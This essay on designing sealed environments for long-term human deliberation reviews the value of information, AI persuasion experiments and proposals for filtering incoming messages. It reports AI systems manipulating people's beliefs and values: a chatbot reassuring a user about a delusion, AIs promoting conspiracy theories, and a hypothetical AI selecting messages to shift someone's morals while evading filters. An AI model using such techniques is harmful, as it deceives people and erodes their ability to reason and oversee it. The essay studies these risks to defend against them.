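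Whether my true reports help or hurt you depends on whether you know how I choose them. Without a report you should refuse the bet, since it loses a third of a unit on average. If you take the reports at face value, either one raises the chance of teal to a half, so you always accept and lose a third of a unit on average. But if you know my rule, you know that I say "teal or ochre" only when the answer is ochre, so you refuse. You accept only after "rose or teal", and you gain a third of a unit on average.

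A liar's testimony can be useful to someone who knows when he lies. In another of Pettigrew's cases, one of three executives has committed fraud, and you can interview the chief executive's assistant, who knows which. If either of the others did it, the assistant will name the culprit. If the chief executive did it, the assistant will protect him out of loyalty by saying it was one of the other two. An investigator who believes this will wrongly clear the chief executive, but one who asks why the assistant didn't name a single person will realize that the chief executive is guilty.

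Das's *The Value of Biased Information* discusses inquiries that are biased in this way. Knowing in advance which way your confidence will move is a warning sign that deliberators could look for. In the handkerchief game, your confidence in teal will rise from a third to a half whichever report you hear. An ideal reasoner can't expect that, because the average of her possible later beliefs has to equal her present belief.

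More information can still be safe for people who don't fully think through their evidence. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, imagines scientists who would notice gamma rays from a decaying ozone layer but wouldn't notice their absence. What they do notice never makes them worse off on average. But someone who follows two questions and remembers only the good news about each can be worse off. Geanakoplos proved that more information is always safe if a person never rules out the truth, recognizes a piece of evidence whenever it holds, and has possible bodies of evidence that never partly overlap (for any two, either one contains the other or they have nothing in common). He also proved that if any of these conditions fails, there is some decision for which that person would be better off knowing less.

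A full seal keeps out selected reports from outside, but somebody still chose the library inside, and deliberators still choose what to tell one another. The handkerchief player gains once she knows the rule, so telling deliberators how a report was selected is the better remedy where possible. That may not be enough against an attacker who can pick from a great many natural-looking messages, which is a problem for whoever screens them.

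### Reasoners who make mistakes

Good's ideal reasoner also has to be certain that she will draw the right conclusions. Neth thinks nobody should be certain of that, since anyone might have a stroke. He imagines a charming stranger at the racetrack who offers an opinion on the horses. You could listen and then ignore the opinion, but you might not be able to trust yourself to ignore it.

In the weather example, even a small chance of error can make the forecast harmful. Suppose you might get muddled and back A in sunshine or B in the rain. A muddled bet loses $1.25 on average, while a correct one gains only 25 cents. If you think the chance of a muddle is more than one in six, you can expect to do better by refusing to hear the forecast, even though it is accurate, free and relevant.

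Looking at something can leave a reasoner worse off too. Ahmed and Salow use a clock with a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position either way, so if it points to 53 you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or one that pays $1 if it is odd. Before looking you'd buy neither. After looking at 53 you think "even" has a two-thirds chance, because 52 and 54 are both even, so you buy that bet and lose. You would lose this way at every position, and you could have predicted it. One objection is that people would put most of their confidence on the middle position, and someone 80 percent confident in it would buy the right bet.

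Having some of the evidence can also be worse than having none or all of it. In Pettigrew's example, a scarf is equally likely to be red, rose, peach or orange, and a bet wins £4 if it is rose or peach and loses £6 otherwise. The bet loses £1 on average, so you should refuse it. Under one lamp, you can tell only that a red or rose scarf is red, rose or peach, and that a peach or orange one is rose, peach or orange. Either way, you now think you have a two-thirds chance of winning, so you accept the losing bet. A second lamp would narrow the scarf down to two colours, only one of which wins, and you would refuse again. Someone interrupted after the first lamp would have been better off with no lamp. Designers who partly open the seal as a compromise could leave deliberators in that position.

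Sealing the environment does little to prevent mistakes, because deliberators can misread information they already have inside as easily as information from outside. Keeping the forecast from a bettor also deprives her of the 25 cents she would gain by reading it correctly. If she can reduce her chance of error below one in six by writing down the calculation or asking a colleague to check it, she should hear the forecast.

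Designers are also choosing for somebody else, and Neth notes, citing a later paper by Good, that the theorem doesn't apply to that choice. Suppose you are sure that someone has bribed B's jockey to lose, and your friend doesn't know. If it will be sunny, the forecast will lead her to back B and lose $2, so you may reasonably prefer that she never hears it, though you could also tell her about the bribe. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved that when two people start with different beliefs, each roughly expects better evidence to bring the other closer to his own view, on average. That should reassure a designer who disagrees with the deliberators about the answer but agrees with them about how the evidence bears on it. It doesn't help with the bribed jockey, because you and your friend disagree about how the forecast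 bears on whether B will win.

### Attention

Good's theorem requires evidence to be free, which is a strong condition. Neth remarks that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. Ahmed and Salow add that you needn't pay every accountant in town to check your tax return. Pettigrew subtracts the cost of the evidence from whatever it would gain you, and also considers what else you could have done with the time.

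A manipulator can make a reasoner worse off by giving her more true information, without lies or faulty reasoning. If a deliberator has one day before a vote and a true, decisive memo on her desk, someone who wants her to miss it can send her two hundred other true memos. A seal would keep those memos out, but a library of ten million books or talkative colleagues inside it could still take up her time. An emulated person with no deadline loses less by reading widely, though she can still think about only one thing at a time. A good index would help her more than a smaller library, if she can trust whoever made it.

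Some information makes people worse off because of how it feels to have it. Schwarz's example is a crime novel that you'd enjoy unless somebody told you who did it. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review many cases of people turning down free and useful information, sometimes because they care about what they believe for its own sake. A deliberator may have to accept some of this unhappiness, since her conclusions will affect the people outside.

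### Other people who react

In another case from Schwarz, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she expects you not to. You may take one box. Looking would tell you only whether it is raining, which has nothing to do with the money. But people who look tend to leave with $1, and people who don't tend to leave with $2. Those who look get less because the predictor acted on her expectation that they would look, not because of what they learn about the rain.

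More information can make a reasoner worse off even when there is no predictor. Kartik and colleagues studied informants who have to pay to disclose verifiable information. Under some conditions, each informant discloses less when the listener has other good sources, and the listener can be worse off with an additional informant or better information of her own. For instance, an expert might no longer prepare evidence for a deliberator who has an excellent library.

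A seal is most useful when information would harm the deliberators by changing how others act towards them. If outsiders know that nothing gets in, they have less reason to adjust their behaviour to what the deliberators hear. They can still react to what they expect the deliberators to conclude, and the people inside can still react to each other. Better reasoning may not help at all with harmful news of outside events, since a bargainer who understands a threat perfectly may still wish she had never heard it.

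### When the values change too

The biggest gap in Good's theorem is that it holds the reasoner's values fixed, while sealed deliberation exists partly to change people's values. This gap doesn't by itself make the theorem irrelevant, because people change their minds about what to do in several ways.

The existing theorem covers Alfred, the owner of the robot puppy, because he cared about inner lives all along and was missing a fact. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a version for people who discover more precisely what they value. Suppose an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. At first they think anything one gains, the other must lose. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so each can have what they care about. London and Mohseni show that pausing to refine your values like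 this helps on average, under quite general conditions. One condition is that you don't already expect your preferences to shift in a particular direction. They also set aside experiences that transform a person.

Even free information may harm someone who can foresee that her preferences will shift. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a person whose preferences change over time and who doesn't know how much today's consumption will hurt her later. For example, a woman wants to stay sober next month but knows that each evening she will care too much about that evening. While she doesn't know how dangerous drinking is, she is frightened enough to abstain. If she learns that the danger is moderate, she will drink more than she now wants to.

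Step 3 of the proof fails because, after learning the facts, she picks the act that is best by her later values. By her present values, that act may be worse than the one she would have chosen without looking. She can still calculate whether to look by predicting what her later self would do after each finding, scoring those acts by her present values, and comparing the average with what she would get by not looking. The result may still favour looking, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

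Present values are a sensible standard for judging whether information would make someone worse off if they are dieting or giving up drink, but a bad one for moral inquiry. If a person's earlier and later values rank outcomes differently, there is always some possible choice where the later self would take an option that the earlier self thinks is worse. A respectable slave trader in 1700 could therefore have reasoned correctly from his present values that he should avoid abolitionists.

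Following Brian Skyrms, the philosopher Simon Huttegger has proposed that a change of belief is genuine learning if, for every decision you might face, you would rather undergo the change before choosing. Taking a hallucinogenic drug fails this test, as does a blow to the head. Pettigrew likes the test but thinks it is too strict, since a glance at the unmarked clock fails it even though you do learn something. Applied to values, the test would be far too strict, because an abolitionist's sermon would fail it just as a blow to the head does.

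Judging the information by the reader's later values is no better. A reader whom Carlsmith's novel has turned into an egoist will be glad to have read it, and almost anyone who has been converted thoroughly enough will be glad of the conversion. The definition of value corruption instead uses what the person would endorse on careful reflection. That seems right, but the designers can't consult this reflective person about what to let in, because the sealed environment is supposed to produce her.

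The critic is right about changes in ultimate values. Good's theorem gives designers no reason either to admit or to exclude an influence that would change what the deliberators care about. A full seal wouldn't rule out such changes, because the deliberators will spend years influencing one another, and a charismatic colleague can convert people as effectively as a stranger can. To justify excluding a particular influence, designers need evidence about what it does to people.

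## How persuasion and novelty can corrupt a deliberator's values

In 2018, Wei Dai described two ways AI could corrupt people's values. AIs that are trying to help might do it by accident, and AIs that work for somebody else might do it on purpose. He took the idea from machine learning, where systems that do well on familiar inputs often fail on unfamiliar ones, a problem called distributional shift. They can also fail on adversarial examples, such as a picture that somebody has altered very slightly to fool an image classifier. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

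### When a helpful AI does the damage

An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer new pleasures that some part of them can't resist, like stronger versions of the video games and social media that already hook people. Even a sincere attempt to find out what they like best is risky, because if a person misjudges a few options, a search for the one she rates highest may well end at one of those. Similarly, someone who asks for the most convincing argument on a moral question may get one that is extremely convincing but wrong.

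Sealing the environment does little to prevent these problems, because deliberators with powerful computers can invent their own temptations and will reach unfamiliar questions just by thinking for long enough.

The comparison with machine learning changed Dai's estimate of the danger. He used to think of human errors as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases, which would mean that deliberators need to take care with strange cases. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. In that case, five hundred years of reflection will probably take deliberators outside the region.

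One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong when they are the standard for judging everything else. He thought he would be indifferent between two completely alien situations. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought some values were less arbitrary than others. A value you learned as a child about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, has a better claim to be yours than one that a cosmic ray put in your brain. Dai thought random extrapolations to alien situations were more like the cosmic ray's value. He also suggested that our values apply to our mental models of the world, so they can go wrong when those models are wrong. For example, many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges whether we are helping.

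The charity case is a convincing example of a mistake because the donor wanted to help and has failed to. It is much harder to say what would make Galaxy Joe's mirrors a mistake.

People often find out late that their values have misfired. If someone leaves a cult after ten years, an outer AI that acted on her views in the ninth year would have advanced the cult's aims. Another reader overlooked such cases in arguing that nobody can solve the problem if people can never tell that their values have misfired, and that people are immune to it if they can tell.

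### Can people catch their own errors?

Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they don't know. He expected quick, intuitive judgements to be horribly wrong outside present conditions, but didn't think this was obvious for explicit reasoning. People already reason well in settings very different from those in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training images.

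Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it was often wrong in the meantime, and that perhaps only a few people especially good at it would ever reach them. Intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and we feel confused when they disagree, but they can also err in the same direction, as when someone reasons his way to what he already wanted to believe. Dai thought Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories showed that human persuaders can get past both, and he expected the check to work less well against an AI that searches harder for weaknesses.

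Shah agreed, on balance, that some arguments probably work on explicit reasoning the way adversarial examples work on classifiers. He also said he had heard from machine-learning researchers that a picture which fools one classifier tends to fool others built differently, so combining several mostly doesn't help. If wrong but convincing arguments are like this, adding more deliberators will protect the group less than one might hope.

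Paul Christiano asked what comparing people to classifiers added to the fact that some inputs make people behave badly. The details of the problem and the possible remedies seemed to him quite different in the two cases. Dai answered that the comparison should make us distrust human judgement much more. Christiano already thought that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values, so the two were closer than this exchange suggests. He mainly disagreed about how urgent the problem was compared with getting AIs to try to do what their users want. He seems right that the comparison can't be used to judge how large the danger is. That has to be measured, and researchers have now done so for at least deliberate influence.

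### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai expected a world of many AIs with different owners, each with a reason to shift other people's values in his own favour, even if they lost more than he gained. An attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, because the target accepts the new values or starts acting to the attacker's benefit, and an AI can learn from that signal. A defender gets no such signal while manipulation and honest argument are so hard to tell apart, though a defending AI as capable as the attacker might still spot some attempts.

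He thought people who feel certain about their values would have another advantage. They can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds, but someone who hopes to learn more about morality can't.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested something close to the attack. They used 56,283 conversations to train an AI to predict how much each reply would move a person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to move opinion most, so nobody had to know why the chosen replies worked. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

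The same method added less than one point, on average, to the leading commercial models of the time. It also learned from opinions that people reported minutes after talking. An attacker who wants to change someone's values for decades can't get feedback that quickly, so the advantage Dai described is smaller for lasting changes. An attacker who could run copies of an emulated deliberator might regain that advantage.

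### How far a conversation moves people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions in writing for ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive, but without them its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with the facts, it had no clear advantage on topics where people already held strong opinions.

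Other studies give less reason to think that keeping the deliberators' identities secret would be a useful precaution. Across 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information made messages less than half a point more persuasive on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

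In experiments on three elections, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one candidate or the other. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the American shifts were weaker but still present a month later, and they rarely changed how people planned to vote.

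By 2026, AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and included a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. These averages understate how much AI persuasion could affect a yes-or-no verdict. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human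 persuader.

The effects mostly wore off. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed the participants in their later experiments after five to ten months. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human effect.

This is somewhat reassuring, and designers could require deliberators to wait a year before acting on anything they had heard. But the conversations lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effects of hundreds of them would add up. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they could return to friends, newspapers and other influences, which people in a sealed environment may have fewer of.

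People's actions can also change separately from their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A designer who surveys deliberators' opinions to detect manipulation could therefore miss a change in how they will vote.

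### Persuasion by supplying facts

Filtering out AI persuasion while keeping the information looks hard, because experiments suggest that the information itself persuades people. Flattery or emotional pressure would be much easier to remove. Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots instructions based on eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

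The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI systems normally replied almost instantly, with almost 300 words each time. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to about the length and speed of a debater's replies, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AIs did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting how fast messages arrive might therefore protect deliberators, but it would also slow down honest informants.

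Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested possible causes of an AI's persuasiveness by removing them one at a time. Their 2,193 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then talked with an AI that argued against it. In the standard version of the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it fell by 9.1 points. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic.

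Their most awkward result for anyone designing a filter was that belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as before, when the AI was told to inform people instead of persuading them. The tests could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so forewarning people or changing the AI's purpose might have reduced the effect somewhat. Still, telling an AI to inform but not persuade doesn't seem likely to leave people's opinions unchanged.

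A sealed deliberation environment should not keep out good information just because it is persuasive. People who gave up a false conspiracy theory after hearing relevant evidence were arguably reasoning as they should, and keeping out everything persuasive would have left them believing the theory.

Less accurate information can also persuade. Overall, 81 percent of the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked were accurate. But when they told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of asking for facts. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a chatbot asked for enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

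In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Deliberators therefore can't rely on that feeling to judge whether a source has taught them something.

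### True claims and false conclusions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used the same kind of conversation in both directions. Their 3,996 American participants picked conspiracy theories they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against each one. Three of the experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, with these average changes in belief:

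| Version of the AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary safeguards, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was not instructed to be truthful, it led people towards false beliefs about as effectively as away from them. Participants thought the version that promoted conspiracy theories was more informative, made stronger arguments and was no more biased than the version that argued against them. Finding out whether the influence was good for someone therefore requires checking whether the theory is true, because neither how much they changed their mind nor how they feel about the change can show this.

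Instructing the AI to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its misleading effect and hardly any of its corrective effect. This is good evidence for checking facts before they reach deliberators. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by more than 10 points in the versions without the instruction, and by about 5 points in the version with it.

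An AI can mislead a deliberator using only true claims. It can pick suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false third. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will pass all of them. The handkerchief game works the same way, but an AI has far more true reports to choose from.

Corrections worked surprisingly well in the first experiment. Right after the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief ended up 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. But the researchers knew which side was wrong and which claims to rebut. If an argument has turned a deliberator into an egoist, she may have heard no false claims, and there is no agreed answer to correct her with.

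Whether an influence counts as manipulation also depends on how it worked, so a test has to examine the AI's methods as well as how much it changed someone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does both in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It records how often a model uses particular manipulative techniques and what participants go on to believe and do.

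### Do moral views move too?

Views on immigration policy depend partly on factual beliefs about immigration, so these studies could be measuring changes in those beliefs while people's deeper values stay the same. There is less evidence about moral judgement itself.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of everyday acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each participant then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change the rating, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. On a nine-point scale, ratings that the first chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the cases discussed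 with the second chatbot hardly changed.

This would be worrying if it held up, but the study's design allows another explanation. The chatbot always pushed people towards the opposite side of the scale from where they started. People who give an unusually high or low answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has spoken to them. The comparison cases started near the middle of the scale, where this tendency would hardly show. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out, though choosing the direction at random would have been a simpler test. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation.

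In another small experiment, with about 41 people per group, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found signs that an AI's reasoned justifications can shape moral judgements by making the AI seem unbiased and knowledgeable about ethics. These two small studies make it plausible that conversation can shift moral judgements within days, but neither shows what happens to someone's values over years.

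None of the experiments tests Dai's claim about novelty either, since their questions were about familiar wrongs and public controversies. There are only hints that people change their minds more easily on unfamiliar questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which fits the result of the New Haven deliberative poll.

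### Long conversations with chatbots

In 2025, newspapers began reporting on people who had come to hold strange beliefs over weeks of talking to a chatbot, a much longer period than the experiments cover. The best documented case is probably Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, whom the New York Times wrote about that August. He spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him.

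The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbot told him, but single cases can't show how often this happens or how much of it the chatbot causes. People who are already becoming unwell may seek out long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a lot of people when hundreds of millions use the product. But we can't tell from this figure whether chatbots contribute without a comparable one for similar people who don't use them. The reported beliefs were mostly about facts, such as a discovery or a hidden conspiracy. A reporter would find it harder to recognize a changed moral outlook as a delusion.

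Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the earlier conversations and told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real. A deliberator in a fully sealed environment would have nobody outside to ask.

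## Screening what comes in

Letting messages in would give deliberators the kind of outside opinion that rescued Allan Brooks. A filter could check the messages first, and it would control which ones arrive and in what form.

When a message comes in, an AI filter predicts what the deliberator will think and do if she reads it, and compares this with what she would think and do otherwise. It then passes the message, attaches a note to it, or blocks it. The filter can't tell which of these is right from the prediction alone, because a good argument and a manipulative one may both change her mind.

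### Notes and warnings

Christiano described filters of this kind while discussing his story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which people hand over factories, finance and defence to AI systems that they can no longer understand. Dai asked how the people in the story would avoid manipulative messages, other than by retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender wanted. If a message would lead him to a false belief, the systems would ideally explain the mistake. If it was a threat, they would help him follow his preferred policy for dealing with threats.

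He thought filtering would be a minor part of the defence, alongside reputations and legal liability. He compared the whole problem to computer security, which may be too hard for civilization to cope with but doesn't seem especially hard in principle.

Adding a note to a message has an advantage over blocking it, since the deliberator keeps whatever is useful in the message. In the handkerchief game, someone who knew how I chose my reports could profit from them. But a vague warning does little. When Costello and colleagues told people that an AI would try to change their minds, the AI still changed them nearly as much as it did without the warning. A useful note has to name the particular mistake, so the filter must be able to identify it.

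Warnings can also lose their effect. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI watchdogs at first explain real dangers, and people act on the warnings. But a model trained to find frightening things can always find some, so people eventually can't tell real dangers from bogus ones and stop responding. The more sceptical AI auditors always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. The story is fiction, but a deliberator who saw "possibly manipulative" on every letter about ethics would probably stop reading the label too.

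### An attack that looks like a conversation

Dai described an attack that would be harder to screen out. Suppose he tells his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, to maximize the chance that Christiano adopts some moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The AI also has to avoid triggering Christiano's filters, so it writes what looks like ordinary conversation about ethics. The conversation may well contain a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI can recognize as false. Dai thought they could recognize it only if somebody had worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy.

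Dai guessed that a filter might deal with this by modelling the speaker, estimating how likely an uncompromised Dai would be to say various things and treating anything very unlikely as a sign that an AI had compromised him. Christiano preferred to look directly at a message's effect on the reader. His main claim was that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. This is clearest when the attacker writes many messages, predicts how each would affect the target, and sends the most effective one. A defender who is equally good at predicting will predict the same effect.

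The defending AI has parity when it can predict a message's effect as well as the attacker who chose it. The chatbot studied by Hackenburg and colleagues was roughly this kind of attacker, since it used a prediction model to pick its most persuasive replies. A defender with a copy of that model could have scored every reply before anyone read it.

### Correcting for the attacker's influence

Christiano used a small model to show what a defender could do with parity. Suppose the question is what percentage of the world's resources should go to helping animals.

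- X is the answer the deliberator would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the answer she actually reaches, having read whatever she has read.
- X″ is the outer AI's best estimate of X once it has seen X′ and her messages.

An attacker sends a message M to raise X′, hoping that X″ will rise with it. Suppose she would have answered 20 percent, and the attacker can predict that M will bring her to 30. The AI can predict this too, so when she answers 30, it subtracts the 10 points and X″ doesn't change.

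The general argument needs a strong form of parity, in which the AI knows everything relevant that the attacker knows.

1. M can change what the deliberator concludes, but it can't change X, because M plays no part in the ideal deliberation.
2. X″ is the average value that the AI expects X to have, given all it knows, including the fact that the attacker chose M.
3. Suppose the attacker could predict that M would leave X″ higher than his own estimate of X. The AI, knowing what he knows, could predict this too and would lower X″ until the difference was gone.

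If I stands for everything the attacker knows, then E[X″ | I, M] = E[X | I] for any M he sends. By the same rule, a predictable shift in the handkerchief game is suspicious.

The attacker can still do harm. If M might raise her answer by anything from 0 to 20 points, the outer AI can subtract 10, but it has to rely less on X′ from then on. With enough messages like this, an attacker who can't steer the outer AI could still make years of deliberation nearly useless to it. M has also changed the deliberator, who will go on talking to her colleagues and may influence them.

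The correction helps only if the outer AI is aiming at X. In Christiano's 2012 design, the AI's goal is to make the deliberator's own number high, so X′ is the answer by definition and there is nothing to correct. A designer who wants the correction has to define the goal by a deliberation that the attacker's messages never reached, which restores the complete seal, at least in the definition.

Christiano listed other complications. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, and an AI built to defer to people would do something quite different from treating their judgment as evidence. An attacker may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't. Dai asked how the AI would compute a message's distance from ideal deliberation. If ideal deliberation meant each person deliberating alone, the filter could compare a person's conclusions with and without the message, but Christiano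 thought it was probably more accurate to see it as something people do together.

This also makes manipulation hard to define formally. We could call a message manipulative if the sender chose it for its effect on X′ and it moves X′ away from X. But honest advocates also choose their words for effect, so the definition depends almost entirely on the second condition, which nobody can check without knowing X.

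### The best of five

A filter that can't compute X might still detect a pattern. Christiano imagined an attacker who takes several things a person might plausibly say and always sends the one that would raise the deliberator's estimate most. Each message would be harmless on its own, but the small errors add up if the attacker keeps choosing in the same direction.

Suppose each natural message shifts her view by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of five such shifts averages about 1.16, so after 20 messages the attacker has moved her by about 23. Twenty unselected messages would shift her by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so they would almost never move her by 23.

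The first message gives the filter little evidence of an attack, but evidence accumulates over several messages. If a message pushes the deliberator harder than a fraction u of natural messages would, the best-of-five attacker is 5u⁴ times as likely as an honest correspondent to send it. Each message the attacker selects typically multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.2. A filter that starts by assigning an attack a probability of one in a thousand would typically put it above one half after nine such messages, when the deliberator had moved by about 10.

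An attacker can move her further before the filter catches him if he selects less strongly and sends more messages. If he sends only the better of two messages each time, he moves her by about 0.56 per message, and each message multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The same filter would typically need 36 messages to flag him as suspicious, and by then he would have moved her by about 20.

These calculations assume that the defender knows how honest letters would change her estimate. Suppose instead that most of the sound arguments are on one side, so that honest letters also raise her estimate by 1.16 each on average. Twenty honest letters would then raise it by 23, just as the attacker's would. The attacker's letters would vary slightly less in their effects, but an attacker who knew this could add some variety. The defender never sees the four letters he discarded for each one he sent,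 which would show that he had selected them.

Christiano raised this problem himself. A defender with parity can tell which of two messages pushes harder, but not whether the push is suspicious or simply what rational deliberation would produce. He thought the problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things other people know but you and your AI don't, or when you have some other reason to want to defer to a process involving them.

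That exception covers most of what deliberators would want from outside, which is other people's experiences and arguments. So the objection seems to succeed against filtering moral arguments, though it matters less for factual claims that the filter can check some other way.

Christiano had been thinking mainly of people going about their ordinary business. He hoped they would put off difficult moral questions until the dangerous period was over, and in the meantime tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. He was more worried that people would not wait, and that they might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them.

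### The averaging test

The averaging safeguard that Christiano and colleagues proposed in their 2021 report relies on their observation that subtle manipulation is rare by default, because it happens only when somebody has chosen their actions very carefully. The safeguard doesn't require anyone to recognize manipulation. Even with the honest answers they hoped to get from an AI, it would be impossible to tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

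Suppose you watch a ten-second advertisement for paperclips, designed by a brilliant marketer. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your time to making them. You can review your reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. But before watching, you had no strong preference among the many advertisements you might have seen, and almost all the possible versions of you who saw a different one think a world full of paperclips would be pretty bad. If the AI averages over all these versions, the one who loves paperclips hardly affects the result. The AI can do this without anyone knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that it was manipulative.

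The test also suggests a way to catch the best-of-five attacker. The average shift from all five messages is zero, so a defender who could see the four discarded messages would know that the one sent was unusual. But the defender can't see them and would have to estimate what an honest correspondent might have said. That takes a model of the speaker, which was Dai's first guess.

The AI also has to predict what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. Comparing its own possible actions is fairly easy, but reasoning about someone else's is much harder. Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case is an AI that knows an adversary may be present but can't identify any of the specific actions the adversary considered. They hope the same rough reasoning would let it estimate the alternatives, which they call plausible but far from certain.

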